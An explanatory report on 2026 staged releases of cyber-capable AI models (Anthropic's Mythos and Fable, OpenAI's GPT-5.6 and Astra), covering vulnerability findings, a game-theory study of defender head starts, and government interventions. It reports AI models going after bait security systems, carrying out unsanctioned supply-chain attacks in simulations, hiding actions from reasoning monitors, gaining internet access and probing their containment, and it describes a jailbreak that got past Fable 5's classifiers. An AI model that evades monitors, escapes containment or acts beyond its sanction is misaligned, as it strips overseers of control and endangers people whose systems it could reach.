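Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April and said it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

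Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It expected participants to search their own and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs, and simulate attacks. It mainly restricted who could use the model rather than which security tasks the model would do.

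On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack on that partner could affect over 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted organisations kept using the less restricted Mythos models, except during an interruption ordered by the US government.

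In August Anthropic gave more defenders the benefit of Mythos without giving them direct access to the model. Business customers can use Claude Security, a scanning product, to run Mythos on their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos for anything else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, which lets a malicious user try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer could still misuse the list of flaws, for instance after scanning code copied from another company, but they would have to write the exploit themselves or get another model to do it.

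In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. By November its arrangement looked much like OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 use the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the most detailed results from Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the model. Opus 4.6, a model already on sale, had led to 22 such fixes in Firefox 148. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the 271 "an extraordinary number" (Schneier, 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*).

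Some of the improvement came from Mozilla's own work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better ways of using them. Its engineers had used Opus 4.6 to build a system that lets a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, which screens out false reports. They switched to Mythos Preview when they got access. The jump from 22 to 271 therefore overstates the difference between the two models.

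Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high in severity, meaning that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate, because the victim would have to take unusual steps to trigger them, and 11 low. An attacker would usually have to combine several flaws, even high-rated ones, to take over someone's computer, because Firefox isolates websites from the rest of the system. Mozilla assumes that any high-rated flaw might be exploitable and spends its time on fixes rather than on building exploits to check.

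The flaws also had to be fixed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and over 100 people contributed code. The engineers also saw Mythos Preview try repeatedly to break out of Firefox's isolation by a route that an earlier redesign had closed. Redesigns like this help protect against flaws nobody has found yet.

Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate about whether Anthropic restricted the model because of a real danger or to create hype. Mozilla's results are good evidence that the model was unusually capable, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had to withhold it, because Mozilla fixed the flaws without testing how easily criminals could have used them.

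Mozilla is optimistic about the long run. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, while defenders had to protect all their code. If a model can find every flaw cheaply, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla believes "the defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all. This is plausible for a browser maker with a large security team, but many organisations could not have put 100 people on the fixes.

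Other partners reported similar increases. According to a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

Anthropic had outside experts help review part of its own search of open-source software. Together they examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had estimated to be serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. The model is good at finding real flaws but tends to overrate their severity.

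### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of how long defenders should have a model to themselves as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and decides how many rounds the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. Each round represents a week. The lab can also release the model to both at once or to neither.

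The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The attacker has to find it and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it. In each round a player attempts one step. Shipping always succeeds, and every other step succeeds with a fixed probability that depends on the player's AI model.

If a step succeeds with probability *p* each round, it takes 1/*p* rounds on average. With Opus 4.6, an attacker has a 0.22 chance of finding the flaw in a given round and a 0.14 chance of building an exploit, so the expected time to an exploit is

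1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds.

A defender with the same model has the same chance of finding the flaw, a 0.24 chance of writing a patch and a 0.29 chance of completing the tests. Shipping adds one more round:

1/0.22 + 1/0.24 + 1/0.29 + 1 ≈ 13.2 rounds.

For Mythos Preview the corresponding probabilities are 0.31 for finding the flaw, 0.26 for the exploit, 0.31 for the patch and 0.37 for testing.

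| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Rounds to an exploit | Rounds to ship a patch | Ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 |

Giving Mythos Preview to both the attacker and the defender makes both faster but doubles the attacker's lead. This is partly because the new model improved most at building exploits, and partly because the defender has more steps to complete, including a shipping step that a better model can't speed up. Giving Mythos Preview only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

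This arithmetic omits attacks built from released patches. Once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, which often reveals the flaw. The attacker can then target anyone who hasn't installed the update, even without having found the flaw independently.

The arithmetic also leaves out the time a patch takes to reach every computer after it ships. In the full game, this takes about nine rounds, based on an industry average of 63 days. If the defender ships a patch 1.5 rounds before the exploit is ready, only about a sixth of computers are protected by the time the exploit is ready. The attacker can keep striking the rest, but does less damage each week as more people update.

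Landolt and colleagues solve the full game, including attacks built from patches, over 48 rounds. The lab tries to protect the defender but is penalized for each week it holds the model back. With two flaws, its best choice is a head start of 24 rounds, or about 168 days, for the defender. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone at once gives an attack frequency of 0.34, and the head start reduces it to 0.27, or by about a fifth. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 rounds.

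Giving defenders a head start is better than withholding the model from everyone, because defenders gain only when they have a better model than attackers. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's losses almost unchanged.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Nobody has measured the probabilities in the game. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate them from test results and the labs' own reports. When the researchers varied the estimates within the range of the panel's disagreement, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on which pair of models they compared. But five copies of one model may share the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

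The game's patching times look too slow for some defenders and too fast for others. With Mythos Preview, a defender in the game needs about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch after finding a flaw. Anthropic reported that serious flaws Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had patched only a minority of the reported flaws. The game has only one kind of defender, so it can't represent both a browser maker with a large staff and a volunteer with no free time.

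The panel's numbers also imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs over three weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, but Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this now takes hours. They found that the probability behind the three-week estimate affected the results less than any other. However, their game allows only one move a week, so it is poorly suited to modeling attacks that take hours.

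The game's most important assumption is that the attacker stays on the older model for the whole head start. An attacker could instead steal a partner's access or use a rival's model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and the UK AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its cyber tests. GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked many attack requests, so its release didn't completely end the defenders' advantage, but any attacker who could get past those safeguards now had a comparable model. The game leaves competition between labs for future work.

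Landolt and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. In their model, each player can see exactly how far the other has got, which helps the defender choose what to patch first. The attacker cares only about doing damage and never about cost, which exaggerates the harm. They had no public data on what a delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of values. A higher cost shortens the best head start, and the 24-week figure holds only for the value they chose. They present their result as support for the strategy of giving defenders a head start rather than as a precise estimate of how long it should be.

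The case for giving defenders access first is much stronger than the case for a head start of any particular number of weeks. It rests on defenders having more steps to complete than attackers, which is true of most software.

### How long were the real head starts?

Anthropic announced Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Project Glasswing, although some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Glasswing was announced. Nine weeks is much shorter than the 24 weeks in the game with two flaws and slightly shorter than the 12 weeks in the game with one.

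But Fable 5 did not give attackers the same help that defenders had, because it blocked security work that could serve either side. In the game's terms, the head start continued for as long as those safeguards worked. In November, more than 30 weeks after the launch, Anthropic still offered Mythos only to vetted organisations. The head start's effective length was somewhere between those two figures, depending on how often attackers got past Fable's safeguards or used a rival's model.

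OpenAI's programme can't be measured this way, because the public had the underlying models first. The game can't represent one model with different restrictions for different users. Landolt and colleagues suggest adding safeguards in a later version, which would make the game much more relevant to what both labs do now.

### Who decides which defenders get protection?

Axios called OpenAI and Anthropic "kingmakers" because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A company left out of Project Glasswing had no right to appeal, and a competitor on the list might have fixed its own products first.

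OpenAI had already written in April that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) adds that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards. This is a reasonable answer for the basic level of access, which is open to anyone who can prove their identity. It is less convincing for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's most permissive model, because OpenAI still chose who could use it. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. That would answer the objection more directly, but Anthropic was still running Glasswing itself in October.

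The labs also profit from scarcity, because a model that only selected customers can buy attracts attention and can command a high price. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens of output. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for nine weeks, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did. But the free credits let large companies build their security work around Claude, which helps later sales, so Anthropic could have had both commercial and security motives.

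Smaller defenders had to wait. By June, about 200 organisations had received or been offered access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools. Anthropic's main reply is that the first partners protect everyone who relies on their software. For example, a clinic that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's 271 fixes without using Mythos. But this doesn't protect the clinic's custom software or a badly configured network.

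Claude Security and products from Anthropic's partners now fill part of that gap for customers who can pay for them. Smaller teams can also start with models already on sale. Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to find many serious flaws, and it advises other software makers to begin with whatever modern model they can get.

### Patches arrive more slowly than discoveries

A head start protects people only if someone uses it to fix the flaws, and most reported flaws in open-source software remain open. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

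The real backlog may be smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the more than 3,000 reports Anthropic sent without an independent check may be false alarms. But a flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if no one has installed it. The models had also flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside experts had reviewed only about 6,400.

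Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some told Anthropic that they could not keep up and asked it to slow down. Three security groups warn in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

Anthropic replies that similar models will soon reach attackers anyway, so it is better to start patching now, even slowly, than to start later. It has also moved some of its effort from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners now use Mythos to write patches, and in August Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Companies that fix their own code are much faster. They patched over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, which used a publicly available model.

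In the game, the chances of writing a patch and of completing its tests affected whether attacks succeeded more than the other three probabilities that Landolt and colleagues tested. A volunteer with hundreds of unread reports would therefore probably benefit more from help with those two steps than from a few extra weeks before the public gets the model.

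## GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Astra: releases held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI picked the defenders who got early access to their security models. In June 2026 the US government began to influence that choice. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit a third. In August OpenAI held back a fourth, GPT-6 Astra, because of its own test results.

| Model | Withdrawn or held back | Who decided | First users afterwards | Wider access |
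|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | US government, by order | The general public | 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | US government, by order | Over 100 US companies and agencies, from 26 June | Vetted organisations only |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 customers | 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | OpenAI, under its own framework | Selected organisations, from 3 September | Paying users and developers, planned for the following days |

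### A voluntary vetting scheme

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

Officials had become more worried about AI and hacking after Anthropic described the abilities of Mythos Preview in April. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was "some truth to it" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

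The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for AI developers. The head of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, would use classified tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities made it a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with officials. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

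Under the order, the period of up to 30 days comes before the trusted partners get the model. News reports, including O'Brien's, described it as vetting before public release. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because the partners would presumably have some time with the model first.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

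Three days later the government put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. 9to5Mac reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

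The government did not use the voluntary scheme, which officials were still designing. Export controls are a separate and compulsory power.

Fortune (2026) reported that the administration acted because it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

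### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Fable 5 from helping attackers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for flaws in a program. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With the margin in place, a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless or borderline material.

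Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets into the safety margin or a little beyond it, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

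Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters he had found no risk that other public models didn't also present, and that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. He added that the action was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wanted to beat China in AI.

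The government's concern was still reasonable. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and someone had found a gap in them within days. Officials could not know whether someone would find a worse one. Anthropic says that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to respond to a jailbreak.

But the evidence that prompted the order showed only that Fable 5 could do what much weaker models already did. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government could have tested first and probably would not have needed an emergency ban. A ban on foreigners also fit the stated danger poorly, since American criminals can use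 jailbreaks too.

### The stronger model returned first

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline.

This order makes sense if the main danger is an anonymous user with a jailbreak, because officials knew who the Mythos users were. But it left out many defenders. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for Project Glasswing's international partners.

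The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the standoff to one additional classifier that Anthropic had trained. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

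Blocked requests still went to Claude Opus 4.8, which in the company's own tests could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The filter may therefore have helped settle the dispute more than it hindered attackers.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks as well. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks by four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score very low on the first criterion, so an agreed scale might have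 led to a milder response in June.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Hours before Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced the three GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is called Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners. O'Brien reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, and it did not name the partners publicly.

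OpenAI complied but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits as the fastest route to a wide release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected to how the administration was choosing customers company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her criticism applies even if every choice was sensible, because a company left off the list had no published criteria to meet.

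Timing is the simpler explanation for at least part of the difference in how the government treated the two labs. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so officials could ask it to wait, whereas Fable 5 was already public when they learned of the bypass. The labs also had very different relations with the administration. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was suing. This dispute may also have affected how the government treated the company.

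OpenAI rated Sol below the Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It therefore objected to the government's role in choosing customers, not to starting with a small group.

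OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company said its partners had helped it test and strengthen the safeguards, which blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It did not describe any specific weakness the partners had found or any change the government had requested. It also cited about 700,000 GPU hours of automated attack testing, a figure it had already reported on the first day of the preview. Most of the documented safety work seems to have come before the government's delay.

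### OpenAI slows down Astra

On 7 August, four weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests run over the previous few days. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

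Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of cyber risks. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. By then officials had briefed selected companies on the scheme from the June order, but had not settled basic questions such as how long a review would take.

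OpenAI was already tightening its security. The July break-in at Hugging Face had started in OpenAI's own testing, and it showed that using a model internally carries risks even when the model is withheld from the public. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

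### What the Critical rating required

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Experts had tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. It also gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

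Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra scored 39% on this version, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%. Astra's drop from 100% suggests that it had seen flaws from the original test in training, though the new ones may also have been harder.

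*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found a similar improvement. On real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, the hardest ones.

The rating meant that OpenAI had to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra itself taking unauthorised harmful actions. The second danger exists even if the model is never released. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the internal safeguards. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and monitored all its tool use. The monitoring system could alert staff to stop a task. Astra also had to pass behavioural tests before employees could use it, then went through a period of restricted use before more employees could use it as a coding agent.

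OpenAI's framework requires such safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but the company learned only through testing that Astra might be one. It then had to pause some work that did not meet the new requirements, so at least some development had taken place without them. A lab can avoid this only by predicting a model's abilities before training it, or by applying the strictest controls early to models that may turn out not to need them.

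### Astra's release

OpenAI announced the launch in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September, 27 days after the August warning. A limited set of organisations got the model that day. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) identifies them as customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access within days.

OpenAI made four main arguments that the release was safe enough:

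- Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring provided further protection.
- At launch, the model would help users review and patch code but would refuse to write even a demonstration exploit. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak.
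- Astra was more likely to respect limits. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after the bait in about half the tests (56% in one OpenAI post and 48% in another). Astra never did.
- A monitor checked the public model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task.

The first two points are good evidence that Astra was harder to misuse than Sol, although a determined attacker can keep trying until one of the 8.5% of jailbreaks that still work also gets past the filters. The third point is less well supported. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

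Later evidence supported that caution. On 28 September the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install. The result makes a general claim that Astra stays within its limits much harder to accept, though it does not directly contradict OpenAI's bait test, which measured different behaviour.

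OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra can sometimes hide what it is doing from monitors that read its written reasoning, at least when testers tell it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in the company's tests. The weakness in monitoring makes the tests of Astra's behaviour more important, since OpenAI is less likely to catch a failure they missed.

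### The British test of Astra

In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a hacking simulation set in a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the AI Security Institute published the results of a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The design had also been through a security review, according to the institute's paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

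| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded |

A fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models worked without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

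The task was easier than attacking a real company with the public product because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended.

The test ran without safeguards, which matters most when judging what ordinary users could do. The public version should refuse a customer's request to break into a company, and the test did not measure how hard it would be to get around that refusal. The results are closer to what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, or what the model itself could do if it ignored its instructions inside the lab.

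A good security team might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off, but many smaller organisations have nobody watching their networks overnight. Because of the setup error, the test can't establish whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. But nobody had planted a route through the network, so they still had to find one. Sol's failure also suggests that the network was difficult even without defenders.

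The test is therefore strong evidence that Astra's abilities grew sharply, but only weak evidence of how dangerous the released product is. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible advice even if OpenAI's safeguards hold, because other developers may soon have similar models with weaker safeguards.

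The institute published this result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so it could not have informed the original decision. Outside testers had some access earlier, but according to the system card, the institute had limited time for its work on how well Astra can be monitored, and that work did not include tests of the model working as an agent.

### Another pause, and doubts among staff

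OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, 23 days after restarting the large run. A research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. In its November account of its safety rules, it says that its strongest models now continually test the containment for weaknesses.

This pause did not withdraw Astra, which was already public. The risk came from newer models that only OpenAI could use. Outside testing has similar problems. The AI Security Institute published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's cyber tests, and on 1 October it described how it had tightened security.

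On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found in internal tests that these were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report relies on insiders' accounts, so it can't establish how common each view is, but the pauses make the concern about containment credible.

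Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals who might jailbreak them, and the lab could cut off a few thousand employees much more easily than millions of customers. A period of internal use can also make a later release safer. For example, OpenAI based Astra's public monitoring system on the one it had developed for its own staff.

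Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. A model used inside a lab may have access to research code and a lot of computing power, and labs use such models heavily. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab that permanently kept its best model to itself could also use it to build the next one, while outside defenders had only weaker tools.

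Outsiders would probably also know less about a model that never goes on sale. OpenAI published a long system card when it released Astra, and the British institute later reported behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had not brought out. Without a release, outsiders might have to rely on Anthropic's Risk Reports and on the few researchers OpenAI has let in.

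## The cases compared: was the lower risk released first, and did it matter?

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for 13 days but has restricted voice cloning for about three years. The table compares the eight cases, using one product for each. A dash means that published accounts of the product describe tests or demonstrations but no clear misuse by customers.

| Case | First limited access | General access | Held back at first | Stated reason | First documented misuse, and on whose system | Rival or open-weight version |
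|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | Larger sizes | Fake news, impersonation, spam | None found by November 2019 | Larger models from others, August to November 2019 |
| Images: DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Realistic faces | Deceptive images | August 2022, Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 |
| Code and browsing: ChatGPT | March 2023 | May 2024 | Internet access for code, submitting forms | Security and safety | By July 2023, ChatGPT (reading paywalled articles) | Bing Chat, February 2023 |
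| Voice cloning: Voice Engine | September 2023 | None | Cloning by the public | Impersonation, fraud | January 2023, ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs, January 2023 |
| Coding agents: cloud Codex | May 2025 | June 2025 | Internet access | Malicious users, planted text, mistakes | Reported August 2025, Claude Code | Claude Code, February 2025 |
| Agents with accounts: Operator | January 2025 | July 2025 | Banking, typing passwords | Safe rollout, learning from users | – | Anthropic's computer use, October 2024 |
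| Finding security flaws: Mythos Preview | April 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 with more safeguards | The model, except for vetted organisations | It could exploit flaws as well as find them | – | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| Held-back releases: GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | July 2026 | The model, except for about 20 customers | Government request | – | Fable 5, June 2026; Kimi K3, July 2026 |

In three of the four cases with documented misuse, the first misuse happened on another company's less restricted product. The lab's restrictions may have kept abusers off its own system. But ElevenLabs and Claude Code also reached the public before their OpenAI counterparts, so abusers had more time to find them.

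### Within a capability, did the restricted version come first?

The labs mostly released the lower-risk version first. In all eight cases, they started with fewer users, fewer features or both. But these are cases in which a lab chose to hold something back, so they overstate how common the practice is. Stable Diffusion, ElevenLabs' voice cloning, Grok's image editing and Meta's Muse all reached the public with little or no restricted stage. ElevenLabs and xAI added many of their restrictions only after people had abused the products.

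There are also three exceptions in which a version with weaker safeguards came first:

- Anthropic gave developers computer use ten months before it piloted the better-protected Chrome extension.
- Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted organisations nine weeks before it released Fable 5.
- The US government let Mythos 5 return five days before Fable 5.

In both Mythos cases, Anthropic knew who the users were, so it partly relied on restricting who had access instead of restricting features. Computer use is the clearest exception because it was open to any developer.

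### Across capabilities, did the less dangerous ones come first?

The capabilities in these cases became more dangerous over time. GPT-2 could write a fake news article, while Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system. But a lab that ignored risk entirely would have released its products in much the same order, because the more dangerous abilities took longer to develop. In October 2024, for example, even the best model for operating a computer failed most ordinary tasks.

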